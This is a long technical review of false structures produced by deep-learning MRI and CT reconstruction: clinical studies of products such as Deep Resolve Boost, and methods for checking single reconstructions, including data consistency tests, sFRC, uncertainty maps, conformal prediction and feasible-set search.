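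The second was a reader study of 60 past cases. Nine radiologists took part, with three reading each image, and they viewed the ASiR-V and network versions side by side. They rated diagnostic quality on a five-point scale and compared image sharpness and noise texture. In another evaluation, one radiologist examined small and faint lesions in the abdomen and pelvis and confirmed that the images were of diagnostic quality. The summary does not include a count of missed or false lesions. Even if there were none in the 60 cases, the true rate could be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, assuming the cases were a random sample. The clearance covers patients of all ages and scans of the head, whole body, heart and blood vessels.

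The summary does not explain the network, either functionally or mechanistically. It says that GE trained the network on one family of scanners and that the network models the scanned object with information from phantoms and patients. GE also submitted software documentation, which may say more, but the published case for clearance is based on performance. According to Innolitics' copy, GE found no new hazards and added no new warnings or limitations.

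In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Manufacturers will have to show that such a system is accurate and robust, allow for human oversight, and give users enough information to interpret its output. The Act does not require them to explain the network's inner workings. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, manufacturers have to satisfy only the older rules for medical devices.

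### Radiologists in the fastMRI challenge

The 2020 fastMRI challenge used SSIM and radiologists' judgements to evaluate competing networks. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2021) describes 19 submissions from eight groups. The organisers withheld the complete data of 894 brain scans for the evaluation. Radiologists then judged how well the submissions with the highest SSIM showed disease. The same team ranked first on SSIM and with the radiologists.

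This is weaker support for SSIM than it may seem, because the radiologists saw only submissions that had already scored well on SSIM and so could not have found a good method that scored low. The organisers also found false structures in some submitted images. One image at 4x acceleration contained a false blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples nearby. One at 8x contained a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. Another had a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface).

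The organisers could recognise these structures as false because they had the complete scans. A hospital that runs a fast scan can check the result only by scanning the patient again, and the two images then differ for other reasons as well as the reconstruction.

### New artefacts with Deep Resolve Boost

*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim and colleagues, 2025) compared accelerated scans reconstructed with Deep Resolve Boost with standard scans at the university hospital in Bern. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and better than or equal to the standard scan's in 95.7% of sequences (each sequence is one series of images within an examination). But artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3% of the accelerated sequences, and new artefacts appeared in 84.8%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were harder to make out. Iagaru and colleagues cite the study's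 results as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare.

If the percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 80.5% of them had new artefacts but were rated no worse in overall quality than the standard scan. An overall quality rating is therefore nearly useless for detecting new artefacts. A reader has little reason to mark an image down for a false structure that looks real, and less noise makes the whole image look better.

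However, the 84.8% figure covers artefacts of all kinds, not only hallucinations. These include ghosting and other faults that a radiologist would recognise at once, and the quoted figures do not separate them from false anatomy. Some of the artefacts were dangerous. In two patients, new spots that could have passed for lesions appeared in the temporal lobes, but other scans from the same examinations showed that no lesions were there.

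The hospital's own summary of the study is more favourable than the quotation suggests. The University of Bern's *University Institute of Diagnostic and Interventional Neuroradiology* page concludes that the software speeds up scanning while maintaining image quality and the visibility of lesions. It recommends using the software selectively, with particular caution when doctors are looking for causes of epilepsy or suspect disease in the brainstem. The hippocampus, a common place to look for the cause of epilepsy, is one of the regions that the accelerated scans showed less clearly.

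### The network or the faster scan?

Some of the new artefacts would probably have appeared without a network. Siemens Healthineers advises users that the position of known artefacts changes with the acceleration factor. Suppose an image is 160 mm wide and the scanner records every second line of k-space. Any aliasing that the reconstruction fails to remove then appears 80 mm from its source. With every fourth line, copies also appear 40 mm away. A reader who compares the two scans would count the copy at 40 mm as new, even though the network had only failed to remove it.

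The company acknowledges two ways in which the network can still make an image worse. At high acceleration, conventional reconstruction leaves clouds of noise in parts of the image, and Deep Resolve may blur the detail there instead. A radiologist can see that a noisy region is unreliable, whereas a blurred region may just look smooth. Removing noise can also make an existing artefact more conspicuous. The company's advice is more cautious than some of the product's publicity. In an article by UCLA Radiology (2025), the department's director of MRI operations says the technology speeds up scans without the usual loss of resolution or quality and calls it "a win-win".

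To separate the effects of faster acquisition from those of the network, one could reconstruct the accelerated data with and without the network and compare both images with a slow scan. Artefacts in both fast images would come from the acquisition, although noise might hide some of them in the conventional one. The breast MRI study *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* reconstructed the same raw data conventionally and with two Deep Resolve tools, and found less noise and more conspicuous structures with the tools. Because the raw data were the same, these differences come from the network alone. But the scans followed a standard protocol that had not been accelerated for the study, so they do not show what the network does when it has less data than usual.

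The 84.8% thus measures the combined effect of a faster scan and a network. The combined effect matters to a patient because the hospital bought the software to scan faster. Whoever has to fix the problem, however, needs to know which of the two caused it. The operator can choose a lower acceleration if the cause is the acquisition, but the manufacturer has to retrain the network if the cause is the network.

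A case from the same hospital shows how much can change at once. Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, report on a 30-year-old man with hip pain. The conventional images showed an intact joint. The images from Deep Resolve Boost showed cartilage peeling away from the bone, and a more diffuse defect, in at least 11 consecutive slices. The fast scan took 2:03 minutes instead of 3:03, and it also had pixels about 4.3 times smaller in area. The signal-to-noise ratio of an MRI scan is roughly proportional to the volume of each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) and to the square root of the scan time. By that rule, the network received data with about a fifth of the usual signal-to-noise ratio:

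(1 / 4.3) × √(123 s / 183 s) ≈ 0.19

This was a very demanding setting, so the case is little guide to how the software behaves in an easier one. The false-positive reading also depends on the conventional image being right. Bosbach and colleagues treat that image as the ground truth and mention no operation that could have confirmed it. A real defect visible only at the finer resolution would also appear in slice after slice. A false positive is more likely, given how noisy the data must have been, but one patient without surgical confirmation is not enough to establish it.

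Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warns that false lesions can appear, or real ones disappear, at very high acceleration. The hip scan suggests that the acceleration factor alone is not enough to judge this risk. Its factor was only 3, compared with 2 in the conventional scan, and its finer resolution reduced the signal far more than the skipped lines did.

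### Neutral and favourable studies

Other recent studies found that images made with learned reconstruction were as good as the alternative or better. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) had three readers search for tumours that had spread to the brain. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, Ruff, Staber and colleagues (2026) studied scans of the eye sockets. Ruff and colleagues' 2025 study covered scans made within 48 hours of brain tumour surgery. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues (2026) compared two knee MRI protocols.

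| Study | Patients | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain metastases (Asari and colleagues) | 47, of whom 21 had metastases | Two learned reconstructions of the same scan | Detection score 0.842 for the newer one, 0.797 for the older; sensitivity not significantly different |
| Eye sockets (Ruff and colleagues) | 25 | Deep Resolve Boost at 4x, conventional at 2x | Sharper edges; no significant difference in confidence in detecting lesions |
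| After tumour surgery (Ruff and colleagues) | 33 | Deep Resolve Boost at 4x, conventional at 2x | Raters preferred the learned images; similar findings of residual tumour at 3 tesla, more at 1.5 tesla |
| Knees (Deppe and colleagues) | 75 in each group | Deep Resolve at 4x with smaller pixels, conventional at 2x | Quality ratings 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale |

The metastasis study comes closest to what a patient would want to know, because it measured how well readers found disease. Two other reviewers had first established where the metastases were, using earlier and later scans and medical records. The newer software's advantage came mostly from fewer false positives. With the newer software, the three readers together marked 244 false positives and found 280 true metastases. With the older software, they marked 332 false positives and found 273 true metastases. The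 true metastases are out of 351, since each of the 117 metastases counts once per reader.

The evidence is still limited. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection score runs from 0.002 to 0.088, so the true advantage could be negligible. Three patients supplied 54 of the 117 metastases, so the sensitivity figures are less informative than the number of lesions suggests. Both programs also used learned reconstruction, so comparing them would not have revealed a faint metastasis that both had erased. The reviewers' access to other scans provides some protection against this, but a conventional reconstruction of the same data would have been a better check.

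The two raters in the eye-socket study disagreed about how clearly the images showed the internal structure of tissue. On one type of contrast-enhanced scan, a neuroradiologist with one year of experience gave the learned images 4.40 and the conventional ones 3.44, while a colleague with ten years of experience gave them 3.60 and 3.96. Ruff and colleagues think that the software makes tissue look more uniform and that the less experienced rater did not notice the loss of structure. The loss was not evident from SSIM either, which averaged at least 0.986 between the two kinds of image in every sequence. Ruff and colleagues also cite a blur metric as evidence that the learned images were blurrier, but they seem to have read it backwards. They describe 0 as the best value and 1 as the worst, and the learned images had the lower values.

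The unchanged confidence does not show that the software hides no lesions, because only 17 of the 25 patients had visible disease. If the software hid the lesion in one in twenty such patients, there would still be a 42% chance that it hid none in these 17.

In the surgical study, a neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiation oncologist all preferred the learned images. At 1.5 tesla they also saw residual tumour in more patients with the learned images, and for the neurosurgeon the difference was four patients. The software may be revealing tumour that conventional images miss, or it may be creating the appearance of tumour. The study cannot show which, because it did not check the raters' findings against biopsies or later scans.

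It is also unclear whether the software caused the difference. Deep Resolve Boost does not work with the type of T1-weighted sequence that the hospital normally used at 1.5 tesla, so the fast protocol used another type. At 3 tesla both protocols used the same type, and the findings were similar. The fast scan also came after the conventional one, which gave the contrast agent more time to accumulate in any remaining tumour. Either change could make a tumour easier to see. The raters still found the images good even though these brains had fresh surgical cavities, which must have been rare or absent among the volunteers in the software's training data. This is a further point in the software's favour, but it is again evidence only about how the images looked.

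The knee study has the most patients but the weakest comparison. The two groups were different people, mostly assigned according to which scanner was free, and the learned images had pixels half as wide as those in the comparison images. Deppe and colleagues attribute the better ratings mainly to the higher resolution. They state that they tested image quality and not diagnostic accuracy, partly because many patients had no definite diagnosis to compare with. One of the institutions behind the study is Siemens Healthineers, which makes the software. That does not make the ratings wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent replication, especially because the ratings are subjective.

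### Appearance and diagnosis

A few studies have tested diagnosis as well as image appearance. In *Deep Learning–Enhanced Accelerated 2D TSE and 3D Superresolution Dixon TSE*, Smekens, Beirinckx and colleagues compared diagnostic performance in the knee and found that a protocol with learned reconstruction at 4x acceleration did about as well as the standard one. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports on a study by Altmann and colleagues of 211 participants, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. Fast scans with learned reconstruction were interchangeable with conventional scans on most measures, and readers were more confident with the learned ones. This result is useful for hospitals that scan many stroke patients, but it may not carry over to fainter lesions, because stroke is common and usually conspicuous on the right kind of MRI scan.

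The best reference standard for small lesions comes from a study of microbleeds, tiny deposits of old blood in the brain. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) located the microbleeds using a different type of scan of the same 69 patients. This second scan is valuable because a false spot in the reconstruction is unlikely to appear in it too. They report that readers detected microbleeds better with the newer of Canon's two programs, but, as in the metastasis study, both programs used learned reconstruction.

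None of these designs has all four desirable features: the same raw data for both reconstructions, a conventional method as one of the two, a reference standard independent of both images, and a count of missed and invented lesions. GE's bench tests used the same raw data and had a known truth, but included no patients. The Bern study had patients and a conventional comparison, but changed the acquisition. A study of a single disease could have all four, and the microbleed study would have come close if it had included a conventional reconstruction of its raw data.

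Rare events would remain a problem even then. The studies of metastases, eye sockets and tumour surgery included 105 patients in total. If the software invented a convincing lesion in one scan out of 200, there would be a 59% chance of seeing none in 105 scans. A rare disease would probably be missing from so small a sample, as it would from the fastMRI test set. Each study also took place at a single hospital and used one manufacturer's software, so the results may not hold for other scanners and protocols.

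Routine use produces far more cases, and a long record of it could in principle justify relying on a network that nobody understands. According to the University of Bern page, monitoring after a product reaches the market is essential, and the hospital's study of Deep Resolve Boost is an example of it. But a record of use contains only the errors that someone discovers. Another scan or an operation may reveal that a lesion was false, but an erased lesion gives nobody a reason to look again, and if it appears on a scan a year later, it may be mistaken for a new one. Without regular comparison scans, or software that detects false structures automatically, a hospital could use a network for years without knowing how often it removes something real.

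## Methods that check a single reconstruction

After an accelerated scan, a hospital has the measurements y and the network's image x̂, but no complete scan to compare the image with. The simplest check is the data consistency test, which needs only the forward model:

‖A(x̂) − y‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the noise level. The test requires neither a reference image nor training data. It survives distribution shift, because the physics of the scanner doesn't depend on what the network has learned. An image that fails the test is wrong, provided A and ε are right.

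An image that passes the check may still be wrong, because an error in the null space doesn't change the measurements predicted from the image, so even a stricter tolerance ε can't detect it.

The test also assumes that A is correct. Suppose the gain of the two-pixel scanner has drifted, so that it records 1.1 times the sum while the software still uses the plain sum. The scanner records 11 for the patient (9, 1), so the true image fails the test and (9.9, 1.1) passes. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, say that the reconstruction absorbs such errors. They average over the plausible values of the scanner's parameters instead of fixing one value, which improved reconstructions in six problems, including CT and MRI. This method works only if calibration data show how uncertain the parameters are.

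### Measured and unmeasured errors

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, draw the two kinds of error as separate maps. They use the pseudoinverse A⁺, which turns measurements into the image that fits them best and has nothing in the null space. In their simulated single-coil MRI, this is the zero-filled image. With x as the true image, the maps are

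measurement map = A⁺A x̂ − A⁺y

null-space map = (x̂ − A⁺A x̂) − (x − A⁺A x)

If a network returns (2, 9) for the earlier patient (9, 1), whose recorded sum is 10, the measured part of its image is (5.5, 5.5). The recorded sum implies (5, 5), so the measurement map is (0.5, 0.5). The unmeasured part is (−3.5, 3.5) but should be (4, −4), so the null-space map is (−7.5, 7.5). The two maps add up to the total error, (−7, 8).

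A hospital could compute the first map for every patient, since it requires only the measurements and the forward model. But this map just shows the result of the data consistency test as an image, and Bhadra and colleagues point out that a reconstruction method can remove the errors it shows by enforcing consistency. The second map shows the errors that remain, but computing it requires the true image.

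In simulations, where the true image is known, the second map helps find the cause of an error. Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images at 3x acceleration and tested it on adults and on children from an epilepsy surgery study. They added phase errors to the test data to imitate a slightly wrong forward model. In their adult example, the same false structure appeared in the images from the U-Net, TV and an untrained network. It was missing from the null-space maps, so it came from the phase errors rather than from anything the U-Net had learned. The U-Net's null-space errors were smaller than TV's in the adult example. On a child's brain they were about as large, and the U-Net's image contained hallucinations.

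Bhadra and colleagues set the map to zero by convention wherever a method adds nothing in the null space. A zero-filled image therefore has no hallucinations under their definition, however bad its aliasing.

### Comparison with a reference, patch by patch

Researchers at the FDA have developed a test that doesn't need the forward model. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, note that developers often lack an exact model of the scanner, and that analysing a large one takes a great deal of memory. Their method needs only two images, the reconstruction and a reference made from complete data. It moves a small window across both and compares the patches by Fourier ring correlation (FRC):

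FRC(r) = Σ F₁(k) F₂(k)* / √( Σ |F₁(k)|² · Σ |F₂(k)|² )

F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all frequencies k in a ring at distance r from the centre. Each ring represents detail of one size. Suppose a ring has two frequencies, with values 3 and 4 in the reference. If the network returns 3 and 4, the correlation is 1. If it returns 3 and 0, the correlation is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. If it returns 6 and 8, the correlation is again 1, because it is unaffected by errors that make the contrast of a whole patch too strong or too weak.

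The correlation usually falls as r increases, because fine detail is harder to recover and contains more noise. The software finds the frequency at which the correlation drops below a fixed level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI. If that frequency is too low, the software flags the patch as a possible hallucination.

Someone has to set the threshold for what counts as too early. For CT, the team consulted a medical officer and marked false plaques, indentations and distortions in five images. They first placed the threshold just above the latest drop among the marked patches, so that the software would flag all of them, and then lowered it slightly. For MRI, they chose the settings that best reproduced one of Bhadra and colleagues' maps. Patch size also matters, because the correct surroundings in a large patch hide a small error, while very small patches produce false alarms.

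The CT experiment used two networks, SRGAN and SR-WGAN, that enlarge images shrunk fourfold. Both were trained on smooth-kernel images, so the sharp-kernel images are the shifted data. The MRI experiment used Bhadra and colleagues' U-Net, which was trained on images of adults, on four images of children's brains.

| Test images | Method | Flagged patches | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth kernel | Bicubic interpolation | 36.8% | 33.85 |
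| CT, smooth kernel | SRGAN | 3.7% | 36.74 |
| CT, smooth kernel | SR-WGAN | 4.2% | 39.93 |
| CT, sharp kernel | Bicubic interpolation | 39.0% | 32.86 |
| CT, sharp kernel | SRGAN | 6.5% | 33.72 |
| CT, sharp kernel | SR-WGAN | 7.5% | 36.05 |
| Children's brains | Complete k-space | 1.0% | 30.54 |
| Children's brains | Zero-filling, 3x | 30.6% | 27.67 |
| Children's brains | U-Net, 3x | 21.9% | 28.18 |
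| Children's brains | Total variation, 3x | 21.4% | 28.13 |

SR-WGAN scores more than 2 dB higher than SRGAN on both kinds of CT image, yet the software flagged more of SR-WGAN's patches. Some of the flagged errors could mislead a doctor. In one image, SRGAN turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. In another, it gave fat the brightness of air, and radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

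However, the percentages also include patches without hallucinations. Bicubic interpolation only blurs, yet more than a third of its patches were flagged. Its rate also rose by 2.2 percentage points on the sharp images, nearly as much as SRGAN's 2.8, even though it has no training data for those images to differ from. The sharp images are probably harder to enlarge by any method, so the distribution shift may explain only part of SRGAN's increase.

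Nobody has counted how many flags are correct. Kc and colleagues found obvious hallucinations that the software missed in one slice and caught in a neighbouring one, and they acknowledge that some of SR-WGAN's extra flags may be false alarms. The CT test images and the five images used for tuning all come from one patient. The number of flags also depends heavily on the settings. For a recent sparse-view CT method, the software flagged nothing with the threshold at 32% of the highest frequency in the image. With the threshold at 48% and smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and the medical officer confirmed errors there.

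sFRC needs a reference image, so it can test a reconstruction method but cannot check a patient's accelerated scan. A hospital could run it on complete scans from its own scanner before adopting new software. Distribution shift is then not a problem, because each reconstruction is compared with a good reference for the same case, but the threshold would have to suit the body part and the protocol.

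### Predicted error maps

Another approach is to train a second network to predict the first one's errors. Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, kept a trained E2E-VarNet fixed and fed its images to two U-Nets. One predicts a lower limit for each pixel's true value, and the other predicts an upper limit. The distance between the limits is the predicted uncertainty.

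The U-Nets learn the limits by quantile regression. If the true pixel value is x and the predicted limit is q, the training loss at level τ is

τ(x − q) if x > q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) otherwise

At τ = 0.95, a limit one unit too low costs 0.95 and a limit one unit too high costs only 0.05. The average cost is lowest when 95% of true values lie below the limit. Training the other U-Net at τ = 0.05 gives an interval that should contain 90% of true values. (The paper states its setting as α = 90%, which by its own formulas would require the intervals to contain only 10%. This is presumably a slip.)

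Such intervals are often too narrow on scans outside the training set. Giannakopoulos and colleagues therefore widened them all by the same factor until enough pixels in held-out scans fell inside. For brain scans, the factor was 1.31 at 2x acceleration and 1.87 at 10x.

On fastMRI test scans at 4x, the predicted uncertainty had a correlation of 0.91 with the true error for brains and 0.80 for knees. A simpler method that predicts the size of the error directly had correlations of 0.69 and 0.24. These figures are for maps blurred to suppress pixel-level noise. Without blurring, the correlation for brains fell to 0.39. The maps are therefore useful for finding unreliable regions but not for assessing single pixels, which matters if the lesion is only a few pixels wide.

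The team ran two small tests of distribution shift, both at 6x. When they inserted an artificial bright lesion into brain images, the predicted uncertainty rose markedly around it. When they changed the share of central k-space lines from 5.3% to 16% or 3%, both the error and the predicted uncertainty increased. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the intervals still contained 90% of the true values.

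The lesion test is also the easier of two cases, because the lesion shows up in the reconstruction as a strange bright spot. The U-Nets receive only the reconstructed image, so they can react to that spot. If the E2E-VarNet had erased the lesion and filled the gap with normal tissue, the U-Nets would have received an image of an ordinary brain. They give the same map for two patients with identical reconstructions, even if only one has a lesion. That map could still show wide intervals for both, but only if the training scans included enough erased lesions for the U-Nets to learn that such tissue is suspect. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unreliable when the reconstruction network is confidently wrong.

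### The spread of diffusion samples

A diffusion model can produce an uncertainty map by reconstructing the same scan many times and taking the standard deviation at each pixel. In the earlier example, where an ideal model returns (9, 1) in nine runs out of ten and (1, 9) in the other, the standard deviation at each pixel is 8 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 2.4. This is a useful warning that the data don't determine which image is correct.

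Now suppose that no training patient had the image (1, 9). Every sample is then (9, 1), so the spread is zero. If a new patient's true image is (1, 9), the reconstruction is wrong by 8 in each pixel, but the map shows no uncertainty. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) also warns that, in ultrasound, samples of unmeasured regions vary only as the learned distribution allows and may miss valid images outside it.

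Even on familiar data, the spread predicts error imperfectly. *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the spread explained 46.2% of the variance in the error (a correlation of about 0.68) in a test on walnut CT scans with 20 projections. The paper calls the spread a strong predictor of error but warns that hallucinations remain possible. Nagler and colleagues made variance maps from 100 reconstructions per scan and found that variance rose with acceleration, as it should, but they assessed the maps only by eye.

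Samples can also miss rare possibilities by chance. If an ideal model gives an alternative image a probability of 1%, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 samples will show that image.

The estimated variance also depends on the algorithm. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion methods with similar image quality can produce quite different variances, which cannot all be right for the same scan. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026) compares samplers using 20 reconstructions from each and cautions against overinterpreting the resulting maps. A low spread may mean that the data leave little doubt or that the sampler has explored too few possibilities, and a high spread may come from an unstable sampler.

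Simulation-based calibration is one way to check whether a sampler's reconstructions are statistically correct. A researcher takes a known image, simulates its measurements, uses them to draw sample reconstructions, and checks where the true value ranks among the sampled ones. If the samples are statistically correct, every rank is equally likely over many trials. The test images come from a known source, so the result may not hold for patients unlike that source.

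A modified diffusion sampler can also produce fewer hallucinations. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, trace false content to the step in which the model moves the image towards something plausible. The next step corrects the image against the measurements, but it cannot remove false content that the measurements don't constrain. Their method moves the image slightly backwards, computes the model's change from there, and applies that change to the original image, leaving the correction step as it was.

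They tested it on photographs, not medical scans. For 1,000 faces with a large square missing, readers who could see the true face preferred the new method in 102 cases and the old one in 10. The 91.1% reported in the abstract is the new method's share of those 112 cases; readers had no preference in the other 888. On blurred photographs of general objects, the count was 8 to 3, with 989 ties. The method may help a little where a large region is unmeasured. It does not label any reconstruction as false, so it would give a doctor no more information about a particular image.

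### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty estimate, whatever its source, into an interval with a guarantee. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) uses it to decide when a scan can stop. The interval is for a quantity w that a doctor would measure in the image, for instance the volume of some structure. From the incomplete data, software computes an estimate ŵ and a rough uncertainty σ. On n calibration patients with complete scans, it also computes how far off each estimate was relative to its uncertainty:

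sᵢ = |wᵢ − ŵᵢ| / σᵢ

Let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores. The interval for a new patient is ŵ ± qσ, and

P(w lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that any ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, because an inaccurate network gets wide intervals. The scanner can keep recording until the interval is narrow enough.

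The proof assumes only exchangeability, and a shift breaks that assumption. Suppose σ is always 1 ml and the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 ml, so that q is about 9. If the errors at another hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 20 ml and σ doesn't change, the interval contains the true volume for only 45% of patients, and nothing in the output indicates this. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates the effect in image classifiers. The guarantee held on familiar test images but failed on images from a different domain. It also failed when only the proportions of the diagnoses changed, which could easily happen between a general clinic and a specialist one.

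*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025), which applies the method to MRI, warns clinicians that even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over patients. For example, if one patient in ten has a rare disease, intervals that contain the true value for 95% of patients without it and 45% of patients with it will contain the true value for 90% of patients overall.

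The guarantee for Giannakopoulos and colleagues' maps is also an average over pixels. A 320 × 320 image has 102,400 pixels, so a 90% guarantee allows about 10,000 of them to fall outside their intervals. All 100 pixels of a 10 × 10 lesion could be among them.

For brain studies that combine scanners, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends one of two repairs, either weighting each calibration case by how much more common such cases are at the new site than in the calibration set, or calibrating separately for each group of patients. Weighting works if the calibration set contains some cases like the new ones. If a new scanner gives every image an unfamiliar noise texture, the calibration set may contain no similar cases to weight.

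Correia and Louizos (2025) observe in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that most such methods also require knowing the kind of shift in advance. They show how to estimate the loss of coverage from new data without knowing the right answers. That would help with a shift visible in the data, but it could not help in the two-pixel case where every patient's image changes and the recorded sums keep the same distribution. The dependable fix is to recalibrate on complete scans from the new scanner, which restores the guarantee for patients like those scanned.

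### Searching for other images that fit

Iagaru and colleagues start from the measurements and ask which other images could have produced them, whereas the methods above start from the network's image or its errors. The images consistent with the measurements form the feasible set, and half the diameter of this set is a theoretical lower bound on the worst-case error of any method. Two algorithms estimate the diameter from a collection of images.

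The first algorithm computes the measurements A(xₙ) for each stored image xₙ and keeps the image if they are within the noise level ε of the patient's measurements y. The second computes the distance between every two kept images and returns the largest. Suppose the store contains (5, 5), (9, 1), (2, 8) and (4, 3), the patient's sum is 10, and the noise is below 0.5. The first algorithm keeps the first three images. Of these, (9, 1) and (2, 8) are the farthest apart, at a distance of 9.9, so any image a method returns is at least 4.95 away from one of them. A radiologist can look at the pair and judge whether the difference would affect the diagnosis.

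The procedure requires no true image and no access to the network, but its estimate depends on which images are stored. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the store grows, if the stored images are drawn from a source that covers every plausible image. A large estimate is a genuine warning if ε is right and the stored images are plausible for this patient, but a small one may only mean that the store lacks the right images. If (2, 8) were missing from the example, the estimate would fall to 5.7, although the patient's data would be just as ambiguous. The shortfall is likely to be greatest for a patient with an unfamiliar disease. If no stored image fits the data, the algorithm returns no estimate.

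The team found no two fastMRI brain images with close enough measurements, so the automatic search cannot be used on this dataset. Because they didn't know the noise level, they judged closeness partly by reconstructing the closest pairs with a U-Net. The reconstructions kept details that distinguished the two originals, so the measurements differed by more than noise.

The method did work on satellite images, where the task was to sharpen Sentinel-2 images from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. The dataset had only 179 pairs of images. The team cut the sharp images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each corresponding to 4 × 4 pixels in the coarse version. This gave more than 160,000 patches, and many coarse patches now matched several sharp ones. One result showed that a patch of forest might also be farmland, which is unlikely in the middle of a forest but consistent with the data.

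On these patches, a diffusion model's worst-case error was close to the theoretical minimum, which is half the estimated diameter. Iagaru and colleagues infer that the model stays near the middle of the feasible set and avoids sharp detail. The error did not exceed the full estimated diameter for many patches, but it did for others, as expected when the diameter is underestimated.

Cutting up the images works here because each pixel in the coarse image depends only on nearby pixels in the sharp image. In MRI, every k-space value depends on the whole image, so the method would need changes to work there.

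For cases where the search fails, Iagaru and colleagues offer a manual test of a particular detail. Suppose a radiologist wonders whether a reconstruction has missed a cyst. The steps are:

1. Check that the reconstruction is consistent with the data and looks realistic.
2. Take a cyst from another patient's image and move it to the place in question.
3. Remove the part of the change that would affect the measurements, leaving only what lies in the null space.
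4. Paste the result into the reconstruction and blend the edges.

If the new image looks realistic and shows a cyst, the patient may have one, because the data fit both images about equally well. If step 3 has damaged the cyst beyond recognition, a real cyst would have left a trace in the data, and a reconstruction consistent with the data would have shown it. Pasting normal tissue over a suspicious spot tests, in the same way, whether the network could have added the spot.

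In the MRI examples described earlier, the pineal cyst survived step 3 and the mass did not. Two satellite examples showed the same pattern. Buildings in good condition could be swapped for dilapidated ones with almost no effect on the coarse image, so no method can determine their condition from that image alone. An attempt to remove a group of houses only blurred them, which means the houses are really there.

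This test depends much less on any training set than the other methods for a single scan, so it should work better on an unfamiliar patient. It requires an accurately known linear forward model, and a person has to judge whether the pasted image is realistic. It also checks only the features someone thinks to test, and a radiologist who doesn't suspect a cyst has no reason to paste one in. Iagaru and colleagues have not tested how reliably doctors could use the procedure.

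## Analyses of what reconstruction networks compute

Most checks on single images treat the network as a black box, but some researchers have tried to work out what it computes. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, derived a formula from the training images and compared its results with the outputs of trained networks. If the two matched closely, the formula would be a functional explanation of the networks.

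### From squared error to an average

Suppose first that a network could compute any function at all, and that training minimises its mean squared error. Several training images x₁, x₂, … may fit one measurement y, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, but the network has to return a single image z. Its expected error is

Σ pᵢ ‖z − xᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives z = Σ pᵢxᵢ, the mean of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. This is called the conditional mean.

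For a finite training set, one can write the probabilities down. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chance that image x produces the measurement y is proportional to exp(−‖y − Ax‖² / 2σ²). All training images count equally, so the best possible output is

Σ w(x) x, with w(x) = exp(−‖y − Ax‖² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−‖y − Ax′‖² / 2σ²)

where the last sum runs over all training images x′. A network that computed this would be dangerous in a hospital. When the noise is low, nearly all the weight goes to the training image whose measurements are closest to y, so a new patient would receive a picture of someone else.

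Convolutional networks do not behave like this. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to two restrictions in the networks' design. One is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. This restriction alone changes little. The best output becomes a weighted average of the training images and all their shifted copies, and at low noise this average can still be a copy of one training image.

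The other restriction, locality, matters much more. In a local network, each output pixel depends only on the small patch of input around it, regardless of which image the patch came from. With both restrictions, the network applies the same function at every position to turn a patch into a single pixel value.

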